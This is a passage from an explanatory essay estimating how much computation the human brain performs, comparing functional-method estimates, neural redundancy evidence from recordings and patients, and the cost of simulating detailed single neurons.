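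None of these values is a good measurement. Even for the retina, one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system, R can be anywhere from less than 1 to several hundred, depending on what counts as doing the retina's job. That makes a confident value of 1,000 for the whole brain hard to justify.

### Is the cortex at least as redundant as the retina?

Bostrom argued that the saving could be extended to the rest of the brain. He saw no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the cortex, and some reason to expect the opposite. Extracting edges is a low-level task, so evolution and individual learning have presumably optimised it more thoroughly than higher thought. If so, the saving in the cortex should be at least as large as in the retina.

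Moravec was less sure which way the difference goes. In his reply to Sandberg, published with Hanson's comments, he noted that evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computation into the retina, because vision is very important and the retina has to be thin enough for light to pass through. His estimate for the brain would then be too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have been freer to find good designs there, which would make his estimate too low. Sandberg leaned towards the second possibility, because the retina is a flat sheet while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, which could have significantly more computing power.

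Carlsmith adds that the retina probably changes less with experience than the brain does, that it has fewer connections, and that signals pass through it mostly in one direction, whereas the cortex has many loops. He doesn't think all of these differences clearly imply more computation per cell or per synapse in the brain, but the difference in learning stands out to him. It also seems important for Bostrom's argument, because an AI that matches people has to learn, and an estimate based on Moravec's edge detector, which never changes what it does, includes no computation for learning. Several retina experts were nevertheless fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. Markus Meister told Carlsmith that there is nothing particularly simplistic about the retina compared with other circuits, and that it probably has a hundred different cell types.

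Bostrom's argument is also incomplete because it covers only how well evolution has optimised each circuit, while the saving depends partly on how well the circuit's job suits a computer. Edge detection suits one extremely well because the same hundred instructions work on every patch of the image. The retina also has about 100 neurons for every fibre in the optic nerve, so a program that computes only what the fibres carry can skip the neurons in between. A region of cortex could be less optimised than the retina and still offer a smaller saving if its work is less regular or if more of its cells send out signals that other regions need. Bostrom's claim is a reasonable guess about waste, but it doesn't set a minimum for R.

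### Hearing, speech and translation

Ray Kurzweil (2005) applied the functional method to hearing, using Lloyd Watts's working simulations of parts of the human auditory system. According to Carlsmith, locating sounds took 10¹¹ calculations per second, and Kurzweil assigned this task to 0.1 per cent of the brain, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom also reported that an estimate from early auditory processing agreed with Moravec's. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates could be wrong in the same way if sensory circuits close to the body's surface, such as the retina and the early auditory system, are unrepresentative of the brain.

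Kurzweil didn't rely on the lower figure for his forecasts. Foresight Institute's 2009 post *HEPP* ("human equivalent processing power") says his predictions assume simulation at the level of neurons, at about 10¹⁶ operations per second. It puts Moravec's requirement at about 3 × 10¹³, on the view that the brain does many things inefficiently and better algorithms can avoid the extra work. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought existing computers were adequate, which the post translates into 10¹¹. The highest of these three estimates is 100,000 times the lowest.

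Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), took his examples from machine learning. Deep Speech 2 needed about 10⁹ FLOP/s to transcribe speech roughly as well as people do. Drexler assumed that the brain devotes more than 0.1 per cent of its activity to the same task, which puts the whole brain below 10¹² FLOP/s. For Google's translation system, he used a figure of 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second and assumed that the equivalent task takes 1 per cent of the brain, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. AI Impacts quotes his conclusion that one-petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) computers exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity".

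The weak point of the estimate is the percentage of the brain assigned to each task. Drexler's systems clearly did something useful with little computation, but extending the estimate to the whole brain means dividing that computation by a percentage nobody can measure well. If transcribing speech takes 0.01 per cent of the brain instead of 0.1 per cent, the estimate goes up tenfold. It goes up again if people understand speech in noisy rooms or unfamiliar accents better than the software does.

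### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Carlsmith made his own attempt with image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of 1,000 categories. Comparing them with the visual cortex has some basis in biology. Units in their early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. One model built on a trained classifier explained about half of the explainable variation in the firing of monkey V1 neurons, more than earlier models did.

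He chooses EfficientNet-B2, which places the correct label among its top five guesses about 95 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a person does. It needs 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so he starts from 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he also needs to estimate what share of the brain's capacity goes into this kind of recognition and how much bigger the network would have to be to match people fully.

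| Case | Share of the brain | Extra computation for full human level | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith describes the inputs as very made-up. The share of the brain that a program replaces may not be a meaningful quantity. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. An answer like "surely at least a millionth" may not make sense, even though it sounds cautious.

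Part of the problem is that nobody quite knows what the visual cortex does. In mice, the V1 neurons that respond to pictures also reflect how the animal is moving, and their response to an identical picture changes with where the mouse seems to think it is in a virtual maze. In recordings from 307 neurons in monkey V1, the picture on the screen explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons, and an average of about 28 per cent in that half. Most of the variation therefore had some other source. A classifier that reproduces the cortex's response to pictures replaces only part of what the cortex does, and the rest may need more computation or less.

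Matching human performance is just as hard to define. Classifiers of that period lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on a set of everyday photographs designed to differ from their training images, although a network needing about 100 times as much computation did considerably better. People also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, including particular objects such as their own mug. Labelling a whole picture is also one of the less computationally demanding visual tasks. An efficient network that also finds and outlines each object in a scene used 300 times as much computation per image, which would raise every row of the table by more than two orders of magnitude.

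For these reasons Carlsmith gives the functional method less weight than counting parts. He is unsure how much computation it would take to fully reproduce the functions, what the visual cortex does, and how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. The visual-cortex figures still give his main range some weak support, because a whole-brain figure well above 10¹⁷ requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to replace 1 per cent of V1.

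### The pocket calculator

The V100 chip's transistor count far overstates its computing power, and simulating a pocket calculator on a laptop shows a similar gap. To multiply two numbers, the laptop can either compute the product directly, in a few clock cycles, or simulate every transistor and wire in the calculator's chip as it multiplies them. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude more work. Simulating neurons may be wasteful in the same way, if programmers could run the brain's methods directly.

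Carlsmith gives the example of the 6502, a microprocessor found in early home computers, which Michael Steil and some collaborators simulated at the level of its transistors. The original chip ran at about a million clock cycles per second. The simulated chip ran at a thousand, on a computer that ran at about a billion, which Carlsmith counts as a roughly million-fold slowdown.

Applying that factor to the brain would be a mistake. Engineers build scale separation into chips, so that almost nothing about a transistor matters except whether it is on or off. The philosopher Rosa Cao told Carlsmith that digital computers get their speed and reliability by ignoring many details of what happens inside them. Brains did not have to evolve that way, and where a neuron uses such details, simulating them isn't wasteful.

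One AI alignment researcher who uses the calculator example allows a factor of about 100 for this kind of saving, but says he is not justifying that figure. He also proposes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI would need to run. This is the top of an ordinary synapse-based estimate, which counts 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second and assigns one FLOP to each. He has not divided the bound by anything, and the factor of 100 is one of his reasons for calling it conservative. Dividing the range by 100 would lower the requirement to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s, but that result depends entirely on a guess.

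## How much of the brain is duplicated or spare?

Some of the brain's redundancy can be estimated from evidence. Neuroscientists can record many neurons at once and work out how much they repeat one another, and doctors can examine people who have lost, or never had, a large part of the brain. These methods provide evidence about averaging and spare capacity, but not about work-arounds for slow cells, because a recording of an inefficient method doesn't show what a better one would look like.

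### Overlap between neurons

Neuroscientists measure the overlap between cells in bits, a unit from information theory. A cell conveys one bit if its spikes answer a yes-or-no question about what the animal sees, where both answers were equally likely beforehand. Suppose two cells convey one bit each. If together they convey two bits, they are independent. If they convey only one, the second cell is a copy, and if they convey 1.5, they share half a bit. *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina* (Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues, 2005) divides the shared information by the information in the less informative cell. A result of 0 means the cells are independent, and 1 means one of them adds nothing.

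Puchalla and colleagues laid pieces of salamander retina on a grid of electrodes, projected films of mostly woodland scenes onto them, and compared 1,838 pairs of ganglion cells. Most pairs were nearly independent, even when the cells were close together, and the most similar neighbours shared about half their information. But a typical cell shared some information with about 114 neighbours within half a millimetre, with an overlap of 14 per cent on average for the nearest and 7 per cent for the farthest. Adding up these overlaps, they estimate that the population repeats each cell's information about ten times over. This estimate ignores overlaps below 5 per cent, and raising that threshold to 10 per cent reduces it to six. Randomly flickering checkerboards gave almost the same total as the films, so most of the repetition comes from the retina's wiring rather than from repetition in natural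 scenes.

It is tempting to read this as R = 10 for the retina's output, but a designer can't get there by deleting nine cells in ten. The tenfold figure comes with a simple model in which every pair of cells overlaps by 10 per cent, and each new cell adds only what the others haven't already supplied. If one cell carries one unit of information, n cells carry

10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) units.

A hundred cells carry just under 10 units instead of 100, hence the factor of ten. Ten cells carry only 6.5 units, and 22 cells are needed to carry 9. In this model, deleting 78 of the 100 cells loses a tenth of the information, and deleting 90 loses about a third. The benefit of adding cells levels off in a similar way in real recordings. In *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population*, a program that reconstructed the path of a moving object from ganglion-cell spikes improved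 quickly as the first cells were added and hardly at all after that.

Saving the full factor of ten without losing information would require recoding the signal, much as software compresses a video. Compressing and decompressing also take computation, so reducing the information tenfold may reduce the total computation by less than that.

The estimate also has more ordinary weaknesses. It is based on pairs of cells, so interactions among three or more could change it. Mammals have 15 to 20 types of ganglion cell, compared with the six that Puchalla and colleagues found in the salamander, so a mammal's retina may be less redundant. But ganglion cells in cats and rabbits cover each point of the image about 40 times or more, not far from the salamander's 60. For the cortex, Puchalla and colleagues cite recordings in which pairs of neurons in monkey V1 shared up to about half their information.

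Some of the repetition may be useful. *Clustering of Neural Activity* argues that overlap makes the retina's activity fall into distinct clusters, so that a pattern with a few wrong spikes still falls in the right one. A digital machine doesn't need that protection. But small differences between overlapping cells might make some features of the image easier for the next stage to detect, and a redesign would have to provide that benefit another way. Puchalla and colleagues also say the redundancy may serve no purpose.

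### When averaging stops helping

The square-root rule for averaging holds only if each cell's noise is independent. Neighbouring cells share many of their inputs, and if a stray fluctuation reaches all of them, averaging leaves it in place. When the noise in every pair of cells has correlation c, the noise in the average of n cells, as a fraction of one cell's noise, is

√[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n].

As n grows, this approaches √c instead of zero.

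Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, measured c because of a puzzle. Single neurons can often detect a subtle change in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer can. If the brain averages over many such neurons, the observer ought to do much better than any one of them. They recorded pairs of neurons during repeated presentations of a stimulus and found an average correlation of 0.12. That sounds weak, but putting it into the formula makes a big difference:

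| Cells in the pool | Improvement over one cell, independent noise | Improvement with a correlation of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 2.9 times |

However large the pool, it reduces noise no more than about eight independent cells would. A designer could remove most of a thousand-cell pool and lose little of that noise reduction. But the usual explanation for the pool is that it reduces noise, and if adding cells stops helping after a few dozen, that can't be the reason for having a thousand. The rest may be doing something else.

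The floor exists only if the shared noise resembles the signal. Suppose a change in the stimulus makes one cell fire more and another fire less, while the noise pushes both up together. Subtracting one from the other then keeps the signal and cancels the noise. Researchers still dispute whether large populations reach a floor in practice. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, reported signs of one. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, disagree. They reanalysed recordings of 17,600 to 21,500 V1 neurons in each of five mice that were watching striped patterns tilted by 43 to 47 degrees, and measured how well the neurons' activity distinguished slightly different tilts. Shared noise made the neurons redundant, but it didn't match the signal closely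 enough to set a limit. In the mouse they describe most fully, information keeps growing roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.52, so doubling the neurons adds about 43 per cent instead of 100. After they correct for the limited number of trials, the average exponent is nearer 0.7.

The recordings come from a 2021 study by Carsen Stringer and colleagues, who found that the mouse visual cortex can distinguish tilts only 0.35 degrees apart, nearly a hundred times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests. If the cells are independent, precision grows as the square root of their number, so about one in ten thousand of them would be enough to match the precision mice show in those tests. This doesn't establish a large R, because the same neurons also have to handle position, contrast, movement and everything else in view. Mice also have no reason to be good at this task, so it is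 a poor test of what their cortex is for.

A 2026 preprint by Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues, *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, bears on Bostrom's point about large pools of neurons that fire in synchrony. They used patterned laser light to make groups of 1 to 16 chosen neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake mice, and watched hundreds of neighbours. They found no threshold at which firing together produced an extra effect. The response followed the same power law, with an exponent of about 0.285, across a hundredfold range in the number of spikes, so a hundred times as many spikes produced less than four times the response. A single neuron's influence on its neighbours therefore isn't lost in the noise. But 16 cells is far fewer than the thousand that Bostrom hoped to merge, and the experiment didn't test whether the mice used the activity.

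### Why a learning brain might want extra cells

The idea that the brain removes redundancy goes back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow both suggested that the senses recode their messages to remove repetition, which would save neurons. By the time he wrote *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow had decided that this emphasis on economy was a mistake, partly because the two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex (V1) alone has about a billion neurons. Information can't be created between the optic nerve and V1, so if V1 has a greater capacity, it must also have more redundancy.

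He had once hoped to avoid this conclusion by supposing that most V1 neurons are almost always silent, but recordings from unanaesthetised animals showed higher firing rates than he expected. He still thought it just possible that the cortex has a large reserve of neurons that hardly ever fire, or that come into use slowly over a lifetime, but he saw no convincing evidence for one. A designer looking for spare capacity would hope to find such a reserve.

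Barlow's other reason was that compressed codes are bad for learning. An animal needs to know how often things happen, and in what combinations. Ten on-off cells can label a thousand events uniquely, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But each cell is on for about half of the events, so no single cell's activity gives a clean count of any one event. In the simpler of two models that Barlow developed with Tony Gardner-Medwin, counting a thousand events reliably takes about a thousand cells. Connections that change with experience reduce that number, but it stays far above ten.

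The thousand-cell version is a hundred times larger than it needs to be for sending messages. A computer could replace it with a thousand counters in memory and update one at a time, which takes very little arithmetic. But the brain's version also adds little to a count of spikes, because most of its cells are silent at any moment, so the designer saves cells but few operations.

The large expansion between the eye and V1 fits Bostrom's guess that the cortex is at least as redundant as the retina. Hearing provides evidence against it, since groups of neurons in the auditory cortex are less redundant with one another than groups at an earlier stage in the midbrain.

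### Counting independent patterns

Another way to look for duplication is to count the independent patterns in the activity of a large population of neurons. If a thousand neurons always rose and fell together, one number would describe them all and their activity would have one dimension, whereas it would have a thousand if they all varied independently. To see where real neurons fall between these extremes, researchers find the pattern that accounts for the most variation, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

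Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, broke down the responses of mouse neurons to natural images into patterns, ranked by how much variation each accounts for. The nth pattern accounts for about 1/n as much variation as the first. The researchers proved that if the variation fell off more slowly than this, tiny changes in an image could dominate the response. Dean Pospisil and Jonathan Pillow reanalysed this kind of data with better corrections for noise in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, and found that the variation in later patterns falls off faster than 1/n. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) extends the work to people.

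In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) imaged a million neurons across the mouse cortex, the largest recording so far. Half of the variation lay in sixteen dimensions, which were related to the animal's behaviour, but the number of dimensions kept growing as they included more neurons. They counted only patterns shared between separate groups of cells, which excludes noise private to one cell. In Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, the group's leader, Alipasha Vaziri, recalls wondering why such a redundant and energy-hungry scheme would have evolved. The answer was that earlier recordings had been too small to pick up most of the activity.

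Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, seem to find the opposite. They used recordings of 125 to 520 mouse neurons at a time and extrapolated to 10,000, after checking the method on a separate recording of about that size. The dimensionality of the activity levelled off by a few thousand neurons. It was low compared with the number of cells, though still at least in the hundreds. The cause is many weak correlations, which hardly matter between any two cells but together constrain the activity of a large population.

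Much of this conflict comes from different ways of counting dimensions. If the variances of 10,000 patterns fall off as 1/n, a method that counts every detectable pattern could report up to 10,000 dimensions. Dahmen and colleagues use the participation ratio, which divides the square of the total variance by the sum of the patterns' squared variances, so that strong patterns count for more. It gives 58 for the same data. The first hundred patterns hold 53 per cent of the variance, and the other 9,900 share the rest.

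Nobody knows yet whether the long tail of weak patterns is useful to the brain. If it isn't, the participation ratio is the better guide, and hundreds of dimensions for 10,000 neurons means somewhere between ten and a hundred neurons per dimension. If it is, there is much less duplication to remove. Manley and colleagues found that most of the weak patterns had no immediate connection to what the mouse was doing. These patterns might be internal thought of some kind, as the researchers suggest, or a by-product of the way cells happen to connect.

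Even a perfect count of dimensions would not give the number of operations. The image classifier in Carlsmith's estimate uses a billion FLOP to produce a single label, while mixing a few inputs at random and passing the results through simple thresholds produces thousands of dimensions with very little computation. High dimensionality is evidence against the idea that blocks of a thousand neurons in the cortex all carry the same number, but it doesn't establish how many operations an engineer would need to produce the useful part of the activity. Dimensionality also depends on what the animal is doing, and the mice in the visual-cortex recordings that Dahmen and colleagues used were looking at a blank grey screen.

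### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in a child. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere* (Dorit Kliemann and colleagues, 2019) reports brain scans of six adults who had the operation between the ages of three months and eleven years. Their language was intact, and the remaining hemisphere contained the usual networks of regions that are active together. The links between networks were stronger than in people with both hemispheres.

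These six were doing unusually well. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer et al., 2004) reports on children treated at Johns Hopkins. Many had serious intellectual disabilities, especially those whose hemisphere had developed abnormally before birth. But the operation itself usually changed their test scores little, and most children's IQ moved by less than 15 points. Removing a healthy hemisphere might have done more harm, because the tissue removed from these children was already badly diseased, and in some of them the other side had probably taken over part of its work long before.

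Some losses are permanent. Patients have a weak arm and leg on the side opposite the missing hemisphere, usually can't move the fingers of that hand separately, and are blind in half of the visual field. Testing also reveals subtler deficits. Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) gave face- and word-recognition tasks to people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. They averaged above 80 per cent correct whichever hemisphere remained, clearly worse than the comparison group. The researchers suggest that face and word recognition may be competing for space in the one hemisphere.

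How well the right hemisphere can take over language depends greatly on age. Elissa Newport and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Developmental Plasticity after Perinatal Stroke*, studied teenagers and young adults who had suffered a stroke around birth in the left-hemisphere areas that normally handle sentences. They understood sentences as well as their healthy siblings did, and almost all of them used the matching areas of the right hemisphere to do so. But they did worse on some tests unrelated to language. In the 1960s, surgeons removed the left hemisphere of a 47-year-old man because of a tumour. At first he could say little beyond swear words and short phrases, and although he regained a good deal of understanding, his speech never fully recovered.

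It seems that a young brain can learn language in either hemisphere, while an old one has mostly lost that ability. This is evidence of flexibility rather than duplication, because if the left hemisphere's language areas had been idle copies, the man's right hemisphere should have carried on without them. There may also be some spare capacity, since the young stroke patients fitted two hemispheres' worth of language and emotional tone into one with no measurable loss in either. But their losses elsewhere suggest that this capacity was not entirely spare.

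Each hemisphere deals with the opposite half of the body and of the visual field, so neither is a backup for the other in the engineering sense. Even if one hemisphere could do everything, R would be only 2. No patient has shown that a quarter or an eighth of the brain would be enough, though the surviving half might be just as wasteful as the whole.

### People without a cerebellum

The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the brain, looks like a much better candidate for spare tissue. A few people are born without one, even though it normally holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons (Azevedo et al., 2009).

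*A New Case of Complete Primary Cerebellar Agenesis* (Yu et al., 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She first stood without help at four, spoke intelligibly at six, and walked unaided at seven, and she had never run or jumped. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words slightly, but she understood language normally and was married with a daughter. According to the report, only nine people were known to have lived with this condition. They are not a fair sample, since babies with the worst outcomes often die young.

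A person can hold a conversation and raise a family without a cerebellum, which normally contains four fifths of the brain's neurons. Leaving it out gives R = 5 if we count neurons. But nearly all of those neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about four inputs each. Most of the cerebellum's synapses are on its roughly 15 million Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry its output. These receive around 200,000 inputs each, for a total of 3 trillion synapses, or 3 per cent of the brain's 100 trillion. Leaving out the cerebellum therefore hardly changes S if S is calculated from spikes arriving at synapses, as in Carlsmith's main estimate. The fivefold reduction applies only to methods that update every neuron at every time step.

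The AI alignment researcher who uses the pocket-calculator example considers the whole cerebellum a massive work-around for the slowness of biological signals. A message from the hand takes tens of milliseconds to reach the brain and return, and a controller that reacts to old information tends to overshoot. A circuit that learns to predict what is about to happen can send its corrections early. Signals inside a computer travel so much faster that it could presumably do without most of this machinery. The Chinese patient fits the idea fairly well, because her movement suffered far more than her thinking. (A robot would still have some use for prediction, since cameras and motors have delays of their own.)

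Other patients fit this idea less well. *The Cerebellar Cognitive Affective Syndrome* (Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman, 1998) examined 20 people whose disease was confined to the cerebellum. Many had trouble with planning, abstract reasoning and spatial tasks, and some had flattened or inappropriate emotions. This isn't decisive, because thinking also depends on signals between slow regions, and a prediction circuit might help there too. Evidence from infants is harder to explain away. Catherine Limperopoulos and colleagues (2007) followed premature babies whose only brain injury was bleeding in the cerebellum. About 40 per cent later had cognitive deficits, compared with none of the premature babies in the comparison group. Early damage to the cortex usually does less harm than later damage. Early damage to the cerebellum may be so harmful because the rest of the brain relies on it while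 learning.

The woman's childhood supports the same conclusion. She learned to walk and talk, but years late. A designer who leaves out the cerebellum's function might get a slightly smaller machine that takes much longer to train, which is a bad trade if training costs more than the hardware.

### How large an R could this support?

The lowest reasonable value is close to 1, which applies if the weak patterns in the cortex are useful, the surviving tissue in patients was always in use, and S already counts only spikes.

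R would be higher if the whole brain were as redundant as the salamander's retina. Deleting cells until a tenth of the information is lost would then leave 22 per cent of them. The saving in synapses can be larger than the saving in cells, because a connection has two ends. If ten near-copies in one region each connect to ten near-copies in the next, merging each group into one cell reduces 100 connections to one. With 22 per cent of the cells left at each end, about 5 per cent of the connections remain, so R is about 20. Perfect recoding at both ends would give an R of 100, before subtracting the work of recoding. These estimates assume that each cell connects to its partner's near-copies as well as to its partner, and that the next region can work without the lost information. Including the savings from missing brain parts would not raise R by much, because they overlap with these savings.

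A factor of 1 to 20 therefore seems defensible for duplication and spare capacity, with 100 as an optimistic limit. This estimate is based on studies of salamanders, mice and a few unusual people, and almost all of the recordings come from the visual system. To reach 1,000, a designer would need better methods than the brain's, or much simpler substitutes for the remaining neurons.

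## Which details of a neuron must a substitute keep?

The simplest substitutes for a neuron are point neuron models, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treat the cell as a single unit that adds up its inputs. They leave out the cell's branches and nearly all of its chemistry. If real neurons do much more than these models do, estimates that count one operation per spike are too low, and S has to be raised before it can be reduced.

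### How well simple models predict real spikes

Researchers often test such a model by injecting a randomly fluctuating current into a living cell, recording when the cell fires, and checking whether the model fires at the same moments. A cell doesn't respond in exactly the same way twice, so a fair test measures how many of the predictable spikes the model gets right. Carlsmith tabulates results from many studies. In a 2012 review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner, simple models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. For fast-spiking interneurons, which inhibit their neighbours, the range was 60 to 100 per cent.

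These scores are good for models that need so little arithmetic, but the test is easy. Current injected into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, where most of the complexity is likely to be. Many of the cells were also in slices of tissue, which lack most of the background activity of a living brain. Naud and colleagues made the test somewhat harder in 2014 by injecting current into a pyramidal cell's main dendrite as well as its body. A model with two compartments scored 72 per cent, close to the 76 per cent that the best models had reached with the cell body alone. But two electrodes poorly imitate thousands of synapses, and nobody can yet record or control all of a neuron's inputs at once.

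Nobody knows what score would be good enough, either. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting conversation. A program could get the volume, the common sounds and the turn-taking right without producing a meaningful sentence. It could also say "good day" where a person said "hello", which would count as an error but make no difference.

### What the branches add

Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, but they also contain ion channels that can produce local spikes. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread over the whole cell. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use scarce energy, so dendritic spikes are probably useful.

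Even so, they may cost little to imitate. Carlsmith takes a neuron with 1,000 inputs and allows 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear step, such as applying a threshold. A point neuron adds everything up and applies one nonlinear step:

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

Now divide the inputs among ten branches. Each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step, and the cell body then does the same with the ten results:

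10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The branches add 11 per cent to the computation, but the gain in accuracy can justify it. When Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues imitated a detailed model of a pyramidal cell in 2003, a network with a layer of branches explained 94 per cent of the variation in the model's output, compared with 82 per cent for a network without one.

Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's investigation, suggested a general limit based on the same idea. A dendrite is a tree whose branches only merge on the way to the cell body, so it can't have more places to apply a nonlinear step than it has inputs. In the extreme case, each of 1,000 inputs has its own branch. At 11 FLOP per branch, that adds 11,000 FLOP, so the cell needs about twelve times as much computation as a point neuron. Real dendrites don't send every input to every branch. If they did, the limit would fail,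 because 1,000 branches would need a million additions. Spikes that travel backwards into the tree complicate the argument somewhat. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found the argument persuasive, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not.

A more serious problem is that the calculation counts operations for every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's main estimate counts them only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 inputs each receive one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond. If the program updates the cell every millisecond, a point neuron needs 1 + 10 = 11 FLOP per update. A cell with 100 branches needs 1 FLOP for the spike, 1,000 for the branches' nonlinear steps, 100 to add up their outputs and 10 for the final step, a total of 1,111. With this method, the branches multiply the cell's computation by about 100. For 10¹¹ neurons, that raises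 the total from about 10¹⁵ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, from the middle to the top of Carlsmith's range.

A cleverer program might avoid much of this. Paul Christiano suggested that it could collect inputs over many time steps and then compute all the resulting spikes together. A branch that has received no input for a while may not need updating. So the tree argument limits the work per update, but the total also depends on how often the branches need updating.

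### Seven layers to imitate one cell

The best-known evidence that neurons take a lot of computation to simulate comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They asked how large an artificial neural network has to be to predict what one neuron does. They first simulated an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit (one artificial neuron between input and output) predicted its spikes almost perfectly.

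They then turned to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The model reproduced the cell's three-dimensional shape and many of its ion channels, and it received random patterns of spikes at synapses all over its dendrites. For every millisecond, the network had to predict the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell fired. Ordinary, fully connected networks failed. One that worked had seven layers, each with 128 channels, and used the recent history of the inputs.

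The network scored 0.9911 on a standard measure, the probability that it gives a higher rating to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. The result is weaker than it sounds, because a second contains 1,000 milliseconds, and at this score about nine in every thousand silent milliseconds still get a higher rating than a typical millisecond with a spike.

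Beniaguev and colleagues suspected that NMDA receptors caused most of the difficulty. Synapses release the neurotransmitter glutamate, which opens channels called AMPA receptors regardless of the local voltage. NMDA receptors also respond to glutamate, but they let through much more current if neighbouring synapses have already raised the voltage, and they stay open for tens of milliseconds. The effect of one input therefore depends on where and when others arrive. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it.

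The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the cell's activity. Carlsmith converts this to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell, or 2 × 10²¹ for 10¹¹ neurons. That is two million times his central estimate for the whole brain, and twice a level he thinks has less than a 10 per cent chance of being necessary. He calls the result suggestive but doesn't treat it as strong evidence, partly because a more thorough search might find a smaller network. Beniaguev and colleagues also expected this and published their data so that others could try.

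### The same cell with a few thousand parameters

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a much smaller substitute than the seven-layer network. That network does not store the cell's state, so it has to reconstruct the state from past inputs. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron stores the state in a small set of numbers that decay at different rates. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates these numbers based on their current values and the new inputs. A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up neighbouring inputs, as a stretch of dendrite might.

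The table compares models fitted to the same simulated cell. The last column is an estimate based on one multiplication and one addition per parameter (a number the model learns) every millisecond, which is about right for the seven-layer network.

| Model | Parameters | Score | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | at least 0.991 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
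| ELM | 53,000 | at least 0.991 | 10¹⁹ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | at least 0.991 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The smallest successful version needs about 1,900 times fewer parameters than the seven-layer network, so almost all of the apparent complexity came from the network that Beniaguev and colleagues chose, not from the cell. But the branches matter for predicting this cell, because the point neuron in the last row does badly. It ranks about 88 silent milliseconds in every thousand above a typical spike, ten times as many as the Branch-ELM does.

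The difference in compute between the point neuron and the best Branch-ELM is larger than the factor of four in the table. A program can skip the weight of any input that hasn't received a spike. At one spike per input per second, the point neuron then needs only six or seven FLOP per millisecond, or less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. In the smallest Branch-ELM, 2,925 of the parameters are input weights that a program could skip in the same way, but the other 2,400 or so are used every millisecond to combine the branches and update the memory. The whole brain would therefore still need about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, several hundred times as much as with point neurons.

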